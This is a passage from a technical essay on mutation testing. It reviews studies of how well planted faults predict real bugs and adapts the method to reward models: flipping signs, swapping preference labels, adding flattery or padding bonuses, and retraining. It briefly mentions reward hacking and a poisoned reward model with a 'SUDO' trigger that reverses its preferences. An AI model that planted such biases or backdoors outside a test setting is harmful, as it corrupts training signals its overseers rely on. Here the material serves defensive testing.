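Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, rejected the comparison at fixed sizes. Four of them had also worked on the 2014 study. One of their objections is to treating the number of tests as a confounder, an outside factor that raises both the mutation score and the number of faults found, as Papadakis and colleagues did. A developer who tries to kill more mutants will usually write more tests, and those tests find more faults. The extra tests are then part of how mutation testing works, so holding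 their number fixed removes some of the benefit that the researchers want to measure. Developers also don't aim for a particular number of tests or choose them at random from a pool.

The other objection is statistical. Detecting a fault is a yes-or-no result, which limits how high its correlation with a mutation score can be. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the limit is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

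where p is the share of suites that detect the fault and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. When half of the suites detect the fault, the limit is about 0.8. When 90% or 10% do, it is 0.58, and it keeps falling towards the extremes.

For one fault in a Java program called Closure, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool could detect the fault. A random suite with a tenth of the pool has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23, which limits the correlation to at most 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.31, which looks weak on the usual scale but is more than half of the maximum. For another fault, 42% of the tests in the pool could detect it. Every suite detected that fault at the fixed sizes Chen and colleagues tried, so they recorded the correlation as 0.

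For a third fault, which only one test could detect, the correlation rose from 0.39 when suite sizes varied to between 0.57 and 0.70 when they were fixed. If size were only a confounder, fixing it should have weakened the correlation here too.

These objections seriously weaken the argument from the low correlations, but they don't show that the real relationship is strong. The limit on correlations also doesn't account for the finding that most mutants behave unlike any given fault. Both groups also found that choosing tests by the mutants they kill works better than choosing the same number of tests at random.

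### Choosing tests and measuring coupling

Chen and colleagues imitated how a developer might use mutants. They went through the developers' own tests in random order, building some suites by keeping a test only if it killed a new mutant and others by keeping a test only if it ran new code. They compared each suite with a random one of the same size. Until the tests had covered everything they could, choosing tests by coverage worked as well as choosing them by mutants, or better. After that, switching to mutants gave the best results. A tester should therefore make sure the tests run all the important code before spending time on mutants.

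Mutants are also useful for shortening a slow test suite. When Chen and colleagues removed tests but kept enough to kill the same mutants, most suites could still detect the real fault. When they kept only enough tests to preserve coverage, the suites lost much more of their ability to detect the fault.

They also proposed a more gradual measure of coupling. The probabilistic coupling of a mutant to a fault is the chance that a test detects the fault, given that it kills the mutant:

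number of tests that kill the mutant and detect the fault / number of tests that kill the mutant

Suppose five tests kill a mutant and four of them also detect the fault. The probabilistic coupling is 0.8, so a developer who writes one of these tests to kill the mutant has about an 80% chance of also catching the fault. The 2014 method could miss this connection. If the developers already had the fifth test, that test would have killed the mutant before they added one for the fault. Unless the new test killed another mutant that the existing tests had missed, the method would count the fault as uncoupled.

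For each fault, Chen and colleagues take the highest value among the mutants, since the many unrelated mutants would lower an average. This makes sense for a suite that kills every mutant, because it must include a test that kills the most closely coupled one, but it is optimistic for a suite that kills only some of them. The highest value also tends to rise with the number of mutants, because a mutant that only one test kills gets a value of 1 if that test happens to detect the fault.

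### Fifteen million mutants at Google

All of these studies examined tests that had already been written. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when developers see mutants as they work. At Google, a tool makes mutants of new code during code review and shows the developer the ones that survive. To avoid overwhelming developers, it makes at most one mutant per line and shows at most seven per file. It also skips lines that no test runs, since the coverage report already flags those, and code such as logging statements, where killing mutants would waste time.

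Over six years the tool produced 14.7 million mutants in about 447,000 files. Petrović and colleagues compared these files with a sample of 3.4 million files from projects that used only coverage reports. They measured testing effort by counting the separate places where developers had edited the test code.

The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more they edited its tests, on average, when they changed it again (rank correlation 0.9). In projects with only coverage reports, the correlation was −0.24. New mutants in a file also became less likely to survive as exposure increased (rank correlation −0.50), which suggests that the tests improved. So developers were probably doing more than writing one narrow test for each mutant they saw.

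Teams chose whether to use mutation testing, so those that signed up may have cared more about testing from the start. Petrović and colleagues checked whether larger code changes or a push for more coverage could explain the increase, and neither did. A team's general interest in quality is harder to rule out. The correlation of 0.9 applies to averages across many files, and individual files may vary a great deal around those averages.

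They then looked at 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers at Google had recently fixed. A bug counted as coupled if the old tests missed some mutant of the faulty code and the tests added with the fix caught it. The mutant had to exist in both the faulty and the fixed code. This avoids the main weakness of the 2014 measure, because every such mutant was available before anyone knew about the bug. Even so, 1,043 of the bugs (about 70%) were coupled to at least one mutant.

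The tool would not necessarily have prevented 70% of the bugs. The researchers made every mutant they could for the lines that the repair changed, while a developer at the time would have seen only a small selection and wouldn't have known which lines mattered. The limit of one mutant per line probably makes little difference, since on more than 90% of lines with several mutants, tests killed either all of them or none. But the developer would still have had to write a test that killed the right mutant and also caught the bug.

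Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs. A stronger mutation operator might have covered 14 of them and a new operator 13, but the other 23 had no obvious operator. If that sample is typical, about 14% of all the bugs had no obvious operator, close to the 18% in the Java study. They also give a similar explanation, that mutants can help developers check that they implemented an algorithm correctly but not that they chose the correct algorithm.

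Language models can also make mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes giving a model the problem statement, a correct solution and the existing tests, then asking for a faulty version that still passes those tests. Every successful mutant shows a gap in the tests. But a mutation score computed from these mutants wouldn't be meaningful, because the method selects mutants that pass the tests. Finding out whether they resemble the mistakes people make would require the same kind of comparison with real faults.

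### What a mutation score is good for

In the 1970s, some engineers planted known bugs in a program and used the share that testers missed to estimate how many real bugs remained. A mutation score would support the same kind of estimate only if real faults were as easy to catch as mutants. A score of 95% would then mean that the tests miss 5% of real faults.

Suppose 70% of real faults are coupled to mutants, and the tests catch 95% of those but only half of the rest. They catch 66.5% + 15% = 81.5% of the real faults and miss 18.5%, almost four times the 5% that a score of 95% suggests. The 50% is invented, and a tester has no good way to find the true figure, because it depends on faults nobody has found yet. Undetected equivalent mutants lower the score, which makes good tests look worse than they are.

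Surviving mutants are still a useful guide to missing tests. For each one, a tester can ask whether the change would matter in practice, and write a test if it would. Google's tool works this way. It does not calculate a mutation score, and developers can mark a mutant as not useful. Testers can also compare two suites for the same code by the mutants each one kills, especially if one suite kills nearly all of them. But a result such as "95% of mutants killed" doesn't measure whether a system is safe to deploy.

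### Why a trained network is different

This evidence applies fairly directly to the code around a reward model. The reversed sign in OpenAI's GPT-2 project is the kind of fault that mutation operators plant. Showing a preference model reasoning it shouldn't see resembles passing the wrong argument to a function. Wrong or missing arguments accounted for 11 of the uncoupled faults in the Java study, so a tester would need to add an operator for them.

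The assumption that the program is nearly correct is doubtful for the network itself. Nobody wrote its weights, and there is no reason to expect that changing a few of them would produce a correct reward function. A network that prefers copied summaries, for example, learned that preference from its training comparisons, and the preference may depend on many weights at once.

The 1980 argument then fails, because it can conclude that P is correct only by assuming that P or a program close to it is correct. Tests that distinguish a network from thousands of slightly altered copies are sensitive to those alterations. But if all the copies are wrong, ruling them out is no evidence that the original is right.

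The coupling effect is also uncertain for learned reward functions, because the evidence for it comes from code that people wrote. The closest match to a badly learned preference is probably a wrong algorithm, and wrong algorithms were the largest group of uncoupled faults in the Java study. A small change to one weight may shift thousands of scores slightly, while a learned fault may greatly shift only a few, such as the scores of responses that mention goblins. Tests that detect the changed weight could easily miss the learned fault. A tester can create mutants with learned faults by damaging the training data or procedure and retraining the network.

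## Planting faults in a reward model

A mutation tool for ordinary code changes one line and reruns the tests in seconds. The same method works for the code around a reward model, but the model's preferences come from data and training, so planting some faults requires training a new model. Two training runs on the same data also produce different networks, so a tester needs a rule for distinguishing the effects of a planted fault from random variation between runs.

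### The procedure

The original should pass its tests before anyone plants a fault, because a test that already fails can't show that a mutant is worse.

1. Choose where to plant the faults. The list of expected failures is a good source.
2. Make the mutants, with one fault in each, and write down how large each fault is.
3. Run the same tests on the original and on every mutant. If the fault is in the data or the training, retrain both several times.
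4. Decide which mutants the tests killed. For a finished reward model that always gives the same text the same score, any changed test result is enough. Retrained models need a statistical comparison.
5. Remove the equivalent mutants, and write down why each one is equivalent.
6. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number that remain.
7. Look at each survivor, and write a new test if the fault would matter in practice.

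### Mutation operators by location

| Location | Operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Flip a sign | The optimiser receives −2 for a response that scored 2 |
| Reward code | Use a wrong terminal value | A shaping potential is 2 at the end of an episode instead of 0 |
| Reward code | Truncate the input | The reward model receives only the first 200 words |
| Preference data | Swap labels | The rejected response becomes the chosen one in 40% of comparisons |
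| Preference data | Add a length cue | The longer response wins in 20% of comparisons, whatever the labeller chose |
| Training | Stop too early | Training ends after a tenth of the usual steps |
| Training | Drop a term | The loss no longer penalises different scores for paraphrases |
| Learned score | Add a bonus for a phrase | Any response containing "Great question" gains 2 points |
| Learned score | Ignore the prompt | The reward model receives an empty prompt with every response |

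Mutants of the reward code and the learned score are easy to make because the tester only wraps a few lines of code around the finished reward model, without retraining anything. But a wrapper imitates only the effect of a learned fault. For example, a bonus for the exact words "Great question" would not apply to "What a great thing to ask", while a reward model that had learned to reward flattery would probably score both phrases higher.

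Randomly swapping labels may not change which response a reward model prefers. Suppose people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 points in the Bradley-Terry model. If a random 40% of the labels are swapped, that response still wins 58% of its comparisons (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The fitted gap shrinks to about 0.3, but with enough data the order stays right, so a test that checks only the order will pass. Real labelling faults usually follow a pattern. OpenAI's labellers, for instance, consistently favoured copied sentences. Swapping labels only where one summary copies and the other doesn't would imitate that fault much better than random swaps.

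### Operators taken from real bugs

A tester could invent operators indefinitely, so researchers have tried to derive them from bugs that developers reported. For *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) read the forum posts and bug reports behind three published studies of faults in deep learning systems and proposed 35 operators, such as deleting training data, changing labels or using a different loss function. Their tool, also called DeepCrime, implements 24 of them. They left out faults that crash the program, because any test would catch those.

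*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) traces the 24 operators to 793 real faults. It also points out that DeepCrime plants one fault at a time, while a real program can have several at once.

DeepCrime also varies the size of a fault. In one example, deleting 5% of the training data has an effect detectable on the training data itself, but the effect is not detectable on the test set until 25% is deleted. Deletions go up to 99%, so the test set covers 74 of a possible 94 percentage points, for a score of 0.79. The size of a planted bonus could be varied in the same way. Knowing that the tests detect a bonus of 1 point but miss one of 0.5 is more useful than knowing that they detect a bonus of 2.

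*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) presents 11 mutation operators based on catalogues of known bugs and earlier tools. Several affect the reward by adding random noise to it, returning the reward from an unrelated step, or failing to record that an episode has ended.

For *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,787 items from GitHub and Stack Exchange, sorted the faults developers described into 48 types, and proposed 15 operators. Three of these concern the reward. One changes its scale, one makes it rarer, and one changes the discount factor. Their tool implements eight operators, but the discount factor operator is the only one of these three it includes, because the other two depend on how each environment computes its reward. Reward testers therefore still have to write those two themselves,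 although they are the most relevant to their work.

Their catalogue is useful beyond the operators. One of its fault types is a shaping potential that isn't zero at the end of an episode. Another is letting episodes vary in length while learning a reward, which allows termination bias.

Both reinforcement learning tools evaluate small tests of the whole system. Each test puts a trained policy in a situation, such as a starting angle for the pole in CartPole, and detects a fault when the policy does worse. A reward tester can reuse the tools' operators, but the scores in these studies don't show how well tests of a reward function alone would do.

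In these studies, some mutants were much more informative than others. Thomas and colleagues compared an easy set of starting positions with a hard one. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with policies trained by PPO, the easy set killed 8% of their mutants on average and the hard set killed 73%. Both sets scored 83% on the mutants from Tambon and colleagues' tool, so that score did not show which set was better.

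But the comparison favours the newer tool, because Thomas and colleagues chose the hard positions using networks trained to predict where each of their own mutants would fail. The 73% therefore applies to tests aimed at known faults, and a tester who doesn't know the faults should expect a lower figure.

### Biases to plant in the learned score

Bug reports come from programmers, so they rarely mention a reward model that has learned to reward the wrong thing. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better source of these faults. The researchers trained a language model to compare two scored responses and propose which feature raised the winner's score. To check a proposal, another language model adds the feature to the losing response and removes it from the winning one. The proposal passes only if the losing response's score rises and the winning response's score falls.

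Even the best explainers passed both checks only 41% to 48% of the time, depending on the reward model. A plausible account of what a reward model rewards is wrong or incomplete about half the time, so a tester who plans to plant a bias because it is supposedly common should run both checks first.

From 50 pairs of responses scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences. They illustrate each one by editing the same answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

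| Preference | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the same point in a second sentence |
| Polished style | Changes "can expect" to "may anticipate" |
| Repeating the user's context | Restates the earlier accuracy figure from the question |
| Broader scope | Mentions other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Assertive wording | Changes "can" to "should" |
| Precise uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

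Some of these edits could improve an answer to another question. Even in this example, a good answer should mention uncertainty, because the user says that accuracy varies by about 2 percentage points between runs. The edited answer is flawed because it invents the 80–90% figure. A tester who plants a bonus for precise statements of uncertainty should test it with invented figures like this one, or the tests may count it as a fault when the reward model prefers a better answer.

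He and colleagues use the edits to remove biases. They add the unwanted feature to the worse response in a pair and train the reward model to keep preferring the other one. A tester can plant a bias by doing the reverse. To plant a bias toward length, for example, the tester pads a response without improving it, labels the padded version as better, and adds many such pairs to the training data.

Their results suggest that the effect may be modest. On a benchmark of reward hacking, the targeted pairs raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points came from targeting the biases. After retraining a model to plant a bias, a tester should therefore measure how much the feature raises the score on fresh responses. If the feature doesn't raise the score, the retraining hasn't planted a fault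 for the tests to find.

Some developers use a general language model with written grading instructions as the reward. Mutants of such a grader are easy to make because they require no retraining. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes 12 mutation operators for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. These operators change the agent's prompt, its tools, its underlying model or the material it reads. Most would also work on a grader. For example, a tester could delete the line "do not reward length" from the instructions, cut off part of the text being graded, or substitute an older model.

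One prompt operator replaces a word with a synonym, and another reorders the instructions. Neither change should affect a good grader. If the tests fail on such a mutant, the grader is probably fragile. If they pass, the mutant may have no fault to detect, so its survival shouldn't count against the tests.

### Deciding a kill when training is random

Humbatova and colleagues train the original and each mutant 20 times and compare the two groups. They count the mutant as killed if the difference is statistically significant and at least half a standard deviation. This works for a measurement such as accuracy, but Fisher's exact test is more convenient for a test that only passes or fails.

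Suppose a test passes on 14 of 15 seeds for the original and on 6 of 15 for the mutant, which makes 20 passes in 30 runs. If the planted fault made no difference, all 30,045,015 ways of distributing those 20 passes over the 30 runs would be equally likely. The original gets at least 14 passes in 78,078 of them, and the mutant does in another 78,078. Together these are 0.52% of the total, so the two-sided p is about 0.005 and the test has killed the mutant.

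With 15 runs on each side, p would be 0.035 if the mutant had passed 8 times and 0.08 if it had passed 9 times. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a fault that lowers the passes from 14 to 9 therefore survives.

The trials in this calculation have to be training runs. If a team trains only one original and one mutant, tests each on 1,000 prompts, and finds that one gets 90% right and the other 93%, Fisher's test gives a p of about 0.02. But two copies of the original trained with different seeds could easily differ that much, so the result shows that the two networks differ, not that the fault caused the difference.

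Thomas and colleagues train ten pairs of models, each an original and a mutant with the same seed. They apply Fisher's test within each pair and require a significant difference in at least half of the pairs. They drop pairs in which the original did worse. A reward tester should look at those pairs before dropping them, because if a planted fault consistently improves the reward model, the original may have had a real fault. For example, if stopping training early helps, the original may have been overfitting.

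The choice of rule can change the verdict on the same training runs. Tambon and colleagues trained 20 policies for each version and tried three rules.

- The ratio rule matches each mutant with an original and kills it if it earns less than 90% as much reward in at least 80% of the pairs.
- The reward rule applies a statistical test to the two groups' rewards.
- The distance rule compares the groups' whole distributions of rewards, and asks whether originals and mutants differ more than originals differ among themselves.

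In LunarLander with PPO, only the distance rule killed the mutant that failed to record the end of an episode. Under the ratio rule, just 5% of the pairs showed a difference.

Noise in the reward was harder still to detect. With PPO, none of the three rules detected it in CartPole or LunarLander under the original test conditions. When Tambon and colleagues changed the masses of the cart and pole, the reward rule detected it in three of the four CartPole test environments, so a policy trained on a damaged reward can evidently look normal until the conditions change. In LunarLander, the same approach detected the noise in only one of eight test environments.

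Bhardwaj's rule for agents is looser. A mutant counts as killed if its pass rate differs significantly from the original's, if the distribution of outputs shifts, or if the verdict changes between pass, fail and inconclusive. With a required pass rate of 85% and 200 trials, 180 successes count as a pass and 179 as inconclusive, so under the formal definition one unlucky trial could kill a mutant with no fault. Testers can check any rule for this problem by retraining the unchanged original with new seeds, entering it as a mutant, and seeing whether the rule kills it.

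### Many comparisons and many training runs

At a threshold of 0.05, a test could kill up to 5% of harmless mutants by chance, or about two or three in 50. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction for the same problem when there are many test scenarios. To apply it to mutants, the tester sorts their p-values from smallest to largest. With ten mutants, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on until one is too large. The mutant with that p-value and all the mutants after it don't count as killed.

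The result of 14 passes against 6 has a p-value of 0.0052. If it is the strongest result among ten mutants, it narrowly misses the limit of 0.005 and the mutant survives. If two other mutants have clearly smaller p-values, its limit is 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and the kill counts. A tester who compares each mutant on several separate tests has to count every comparison. Combining the tests into one overall pass or fail reduces the number of comparisons but hides which test detected the fault, so the separate results are worth recording too.

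Retraining is the slowest part of planting faults. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Mutation analysis took more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, which retrains its mutants, and less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, which alters the trained network directly. But DeepMutation++'s mutants were less like real faults, according to an earlier study by the same group.

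Ahmed and colleagues tried to get realistic mutants without the retraining. They collected 25,252 pairs of original and mutated classifiers from 71 programs. They held back nine programs for testing and used pairs from the rest to train a network to predict how a fault would have changed the weights. On 12 programs with real faults, the network's mutants behaved more like the faulty programs than mutants from DeepMutation++ did. But they weren't significantly better than random changes of the same size, so some of the method's success may come from choosing a suitable size of change. The classifiers were also small and simple, so the method may not work on a reward model with billions of weights.

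Bhardwaj estimates that running an agent through 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 with the most expensive models, and every mutant would add a similar cost. In his experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the average number of trials from 100 to 22. Every agent in those experiments passed every time, so a borderline mutant would probably need more trials.

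A tester can save most of the compute by using wrappers wherever possible and retraining the reward model only for faults in the data or the training. Training a smaller reward model on the same comparisons would also save compute, but the tester would have to assume that the faults affect both models in the same way.

### Equivalence depends on how the reward is used

Consider a mutant that doubles every score. In plain reinforcement learning it is equivalent, in the sense that the best policy stays the same. With a fixed KL penalty it acts like halving β, because training then maximises the average of

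2r − β × log(π/π₀) = 2 × [r − (β/2) × log(π/π₀)]

where r is the original score, π is the probability of the response under the trained policy and π₀ is its probability under the starting policy. The 2 in front of the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best, but the smaller penalty inside it lets the policy move further from its starting point.

The size of the effect follows from the formula for the best policy, in which a response's probability is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 points higher. With β at 0.05, the higher-scoring response becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so it appears 88% of the time. Doubling the reward raises the ratio to e⁴, or about 55, and the response appears 98% of the time. If the 0.1 points came from a harmless quirk, such as a slight preference for numbered lists, the best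 policy under the doubled reward would use numbered lists almost every time.

Other details of the system can break the equivalence. If the code caps scores at 5, doubling scores of 3 and 4 makes them tie. Training may also fall short of the best policy, and scale can strongly affect what a policy learns in practice, so Thomas and colleagues' catalogue of real faults includes missing or unnecessary scaling of the reward. A tester should therefore record the setting along with the verdict, for example "equivalent for best-of-16 with no cap".

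The automatic methods for finding equivalent mutants don't suit reward models well. DeepCrime and μPRL treat a mutant as equivalent if it shows no difference from the original even on the training data or in the training situations. *MuFF* (2025), which mutates finished networks, uses the same definition. Bhardwaj presumes equivalence when repeated trials find no significant difference, and acknowledges that this may wrongly exclude subtle faults and so inflate the score.

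For a reward model, those subtle faults may be the important ones. A planted fault might add a 5-point bonus for a strange phrase that appears in one training response in 100,000. Accuracy on the training comparisons would barely change, so under the rule the tester would discard the mutant as likely equivalent. But a policy trained on that reward could learn to write the phrase in every response. The tester has to argue for equivalence from how the system uses the score, as with doubling, and keep the mutant in the count if there is no such argument.

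An easy task can also make a version with a real fault look equivalent to the original. In CartPole with PPO, only 10% of Thomas and colleagues' mutant settings were distinguishable from the original in the training situations, compared with 85% in LunarLander.

### A constructed example with ten mutants

This example and its results are invented. A company has a chatbot that answers cooking questions. The chatbot writes 16 answers to each question, and a reward model picks one. The company has three tests.

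- In 40 pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, the safe one must score higher at least 36 times.
- The same must hold after the unsafe answers gain a friendly opening, and again after they gain an invented confidence figure.
- For 20 pairs of questions, each question's own answer must beat the other question's answer. This test compares scores only within a prompt.

A reward model must pass all three tests to count as passing, and the finished one does. The company retrains 15 copies of each of the four mutants with faults in the data or training. It also retrains 15 copies of the original, and 14 of those pass.

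| Mutant | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The score has the wrong sign | Fails | Killed |
| The reward model receives only the first 200 words | Passes | Survives |
| Every score is doubled | Passes | Equivalent |
| 40% of labels change sides at random | 4 of 15 pass (p = 0.0005) | Killed |
| The longer response wins in 20% of comparisons | 9 of 15 pass (p = 0.08) | Survives |
| Training stops after a tenth of the steps | 6 of 15 pass (p = 0.005) | Killed |
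| The loss leaves out the rejected response | 1 of 15 passes (p = 0.000003) | Killed |
| "Great question" earns 2 points | Fails | Killed |
| An invented confidence figure earns 2 points | Fails | Killed |
| The reward model receives an empty prompt | Fails | Killed |

Only the four retrained mutants need the correction for multiple comparisons. The limits for their p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and three of the four mutants count as killed. The mutant that doubles the scores is equivalent to the original model because the company uses only the order of the scores, so the mutation score excludes it. The tests killed seven of the other nine mutants, for a mutation score of 7/9, or 78%.

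The work took 75 training runs of two hours each, or 150 hours in total. Of these, 15 were for the original and 60 for the mutants. Retraining for all ten mutants would have brought the total to 165 runs.

The truncated mutant survived because every answer in the tests was shorter than 200 words. The company writes a fourth test with 20 pairs of long answers about storing leftovers. The answers in each pair are identical for the first 250 words. Then one says to put the cooked rice in the fridge within an hour, and the other says to leave it on the counter overnight. The safe version must score higher in at least 18 pairs. The mutant receives the same text for both versions, so it scores them equally in every pair and fails the test.

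The company also runs the new test on the original reward model. If the original fails too, it has a real fault, perhaps a forgotten length limit. If it passes, the mutation score rises to 8/9, or 89%. *DeepMetis* (2021) automates a similar step for other deep learning systems by generating new inputs that kill surviving mutants.

The result for the length mutant is less clear, because the five fewer passes could be due to the planted fault or to luck. With 30 copies of each and the same pass rates, p would be about 0.005. The company would have to settle on 30 copies before starting, since adding runs until the result becomes significant makes false kills more likely. Writing a test in which the unsafe answer is twice as long as the safe one may be cheaper than running more copies.

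Suppose the company later trains the chatbot with PPO and a fixed KL penalty. Doubling the score is now a real fault, and none of the four tests detects it. The mutation score falls from 8/9 to 8/10, although the tests and the reward model are unchanged.

To detect this mutant, the company needs to test the gaps between scores. It can collect pairs in which people preferred one response about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 point. Doubling the reward widens the gap to 2 points, which predicts a preference rate of 88%, so a test that allows an error of 5 percentage points would catch it.

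The original 78% also depended on which mutants the company chose. If it had planted bonuses for nine other friendly phrases as well, and the style test had caught them all, the score would have been 16/18, or 89%, with the same tests. Humbatova and colleagues call such mutants redundant, and look for them by checking whether the inputs that kill one mutant also kill another.

### Evidence that the score predicts failures

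No published study appears to have calculated a mutation score for a reward model's tests and compared it with later failures. Researchers have planted faults in reward models for other purposes. Malik and colleagues flipped preferences to see how poor reward models affect training. The poisoned model that reverses its preferences at the word "SUDO" was built to test an attack. Neither experiment measured how many planted faults a set of tests caught.

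*MIST-RL* (2026) uses mutants to compute a reward rather than to test a reward model. It trains a language model to write software tests and rewards it for tests that catch faults its earlier ones missed. The method may produce better tests of the code around a reward model, but it isn't evidence about the reward model itself.

Bhardwaj gives a formula that links the two for agents. If the tests have a mutation score of τ, the chance of detecting a real fault is at least

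τ × (1 − exp(−δ/δ₀))

where δ is the fault's effect on behaviour and δ₀ is a scale set by the average effect of one mutation. With a score of 0.78 and a fault for which δ equals δ₀, this gives 0.78 × 0.63, or about 49%. The formula assumes that real faults in agents are coupled to the planted ones, and Bhardwaj says that nobody has tested this at scale. Experiments with deliberately planted faults were still in preparation when the paper appeared.

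Until someone measures that coupling for reward models, a score of 78% doesn't imply any particular failure rate after deployment.

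## How well component tests predict whole-system failures

Planted faults stand in for real failures. Researchers can also run whole systems and check whether the components that passed small tests caused fewer problems. For ordinary software, they have done this with crash reports. For driving policies trained by imitation learning, they have scored the same network on recorded data and in a driving simulator.

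### Unit-tested code in Eclipse

Eclipse is a program for writing other programs. When it crashes, it can send its developers a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running, with the one where the error surfaced at the top. Java programmers call these functions methods, and group related methods into classes.

Chioteli, Batas and Spinellis (2020), in *Does Unit-Tested Code Crash?*, extracted 9,523 methods that appeared in the top ten lines of a trace in 126,026 crash reports from one release. They counted a method as crashed if it was ever on the top line, and as unit-tested if its class had its own tests and the test suite ran more than 98.3% of the method's lines.

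| | Crashed | Did not crash | Total | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-tested | 67 | 522 | 589 | 11.4% |
| Other | 1,099 | 7,835 | 8,934 | 12.3% |

The tested methods had 8.5% lower odds of a crash than the others (odds ratio 0.915). If testing had no effect, a ratio this low or lower would occur by chance about 28% of the time (p = 0.278).

The data are also consistent with unit testing reducing crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, calculated from the table, runs from about 0.70 to 1.19, so unit testing might cut the odds of a crash by 30% or be associated with a 19% increase. The table also includes only methods that appeared in crash reports. Even those in the "did not crash" column appeared further down a trace. The table therefore leaves out any method that good tests kept out of crash reports entirely.

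Chioteli and colleagues warn that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Their main explanation is that developers probably write unit tests for complicated code where they expect faults. Suppose the tested methods would have crashed 20% of the time without tests, and the tests prevented almost half of those crashes. They would then crash about 11% of the time and look no better than simple, untested code.

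The release was also mature. Its unit tests had probably exposed many faults that developers fixed during development, so those faults never reached the crash reports. Every crash in the data came from an unhandled exception, an error signal that no part of the program dealt with, and unit tests seldom check for those.

Chioteli and colleagues then read the code of the 67 tested methods that had crashed. Some weren't faulty but were written to report errors that had happened elsewhere. Others stopped the program on purpose when something impossible seemed to have happened. One real fault was in a method called getPath, which crashed when another part of the program passed it an empty value. The tests had called getPath many times while preparing to test other things, so its lines counted as tested in the coverage measure, but no test had checked getPath itself with an empty value.

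A company that compared its heavily tested reward functions with its lightly tested ones would face the same bias, since people test most where they expect trouble. It would learn more by running the same tests on every reward function.

### Failures that a small test could have reproduced

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 severe failures from user reports on five systems that store or process data across many machines, such as the database HBase. A unit test could reproduce 153 of them, or 77%.

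This is compatible with the Eclipse result, because a fault may be easy to reproduce with a small test that nobody wrote. The Eclipse table covers tests that existed before the crashes, while the 77% figure refers to tests that someone could write after learning what went wrong. The developers' own unit tests and other checks had missed all 198 failures.

Finding the right test beforehand is much harder. In 77% of the failures (coincidentally the same figure), more than one event had to happen first, and in 88% of those the order mattered. Yuan and colleagues list eight types of event, such as starting a service or losing contact with a machine. There are 336 possible sequences of three different types (8 × 7 × 6), and the tester still has to guess which file or machine each event involves.

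Their idea of a unit test is also broader than a test of one isolated component. Their printed example reproduces a failure in which HBase lost new data. A server dropped off the network, so the master server began recovering that server's data from its log. The first server then came back, started a new log and accepted more data, but its replacement had only the data from the old log. The test starts three connected processes, repeats these steps and checks whether all the data survived. In this report, that would count as a small whole-system test. Nobody knows what share of the 198 failures a test of one isolated component could reproduce, but it must be lower than 77%.

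The failures typically happened on large clusters, but 98% of them could occur on three machines or fewer. For a learned reward function, the equivalent of such a small whole system is a short training run with a small policy and the real code around the reward.

Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access. In 92% of these, the software detected an error that needn't have been serious, then handled it badly. In 35%, the mistake was trivial, such as error-handling code that did nothing or contained only a note to finish it later. In another 23%, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the fault.

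Reward code also has to handle errors. Suppose a grading model normally gives scores from −8 to −1, and the program records 0 whenever the grader times out. A response that causes a timeout then earns the highest reward. A unit test can simulate a timeout in a few lines and check which reward the optimiser receives.

*Testability First!* (2019) helps explain why such tests often don't exist. Of 244 components affected by bugs, only eight had unit tests. The researchers inspected the code behind 200 randomly chosen bugs and judged 140 of them hard to test. Some components did too many jobs at once, some depended on many others, and some had no exact definition of correct behaviour. Learned rewards usually lack such a definition too.

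### What unit and integration tests each catch

Integration tests check several components together, so they fall between unit tests and whole-system tests. *Are Unit and Integration Test Definitions Still Valid for Modern Java Projects?* (Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski, 2019) compared unit and integration tests, 38,782 in total, on planted faults of several types. It found no evidence that either kind of test was better at catching any type of fault, although textbooks describe integration tests as better at finding faults in the connections between components.

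*An Analysis of the Differences between Unit and Integration Tests* (Trautsch, 2019) covers 17 projects and 627,507 mutants. With tests classified by a standard definition, integration tests caught 181 faulty connections per thousand lines of test code and unit tests caught 126. Textbooks predict this difference, but it varied too much between projects to be statistically significant. Among the mutants hardest to kill, unit tests did better, with 1.2 against 0.6. Because Trautsch ran 30 comparisons, each needed a p-value below 0.0002. With 17 projects, only a very large difference could reach that, so the two kinds of test may differ more than the lack of a significant result suggests.

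Going by the developers' own labels, unit and integration tests mostly caught different mutants. Of the mutants that any test killed, unit tests alone killed 36%, integration tests alone killed 38%, and both kinds killed 25%.

Unit tests were better at showing where a fault was. When tests were classified by the standard definition, the planted fault was on average about three calls deep if a unit test caught it and between seven and eight if an integration test did, so a unit test left developers less code to search. When tests were classified by the developers' own labels, the averages were about six and eleven calls, and the difference wasn't significant.

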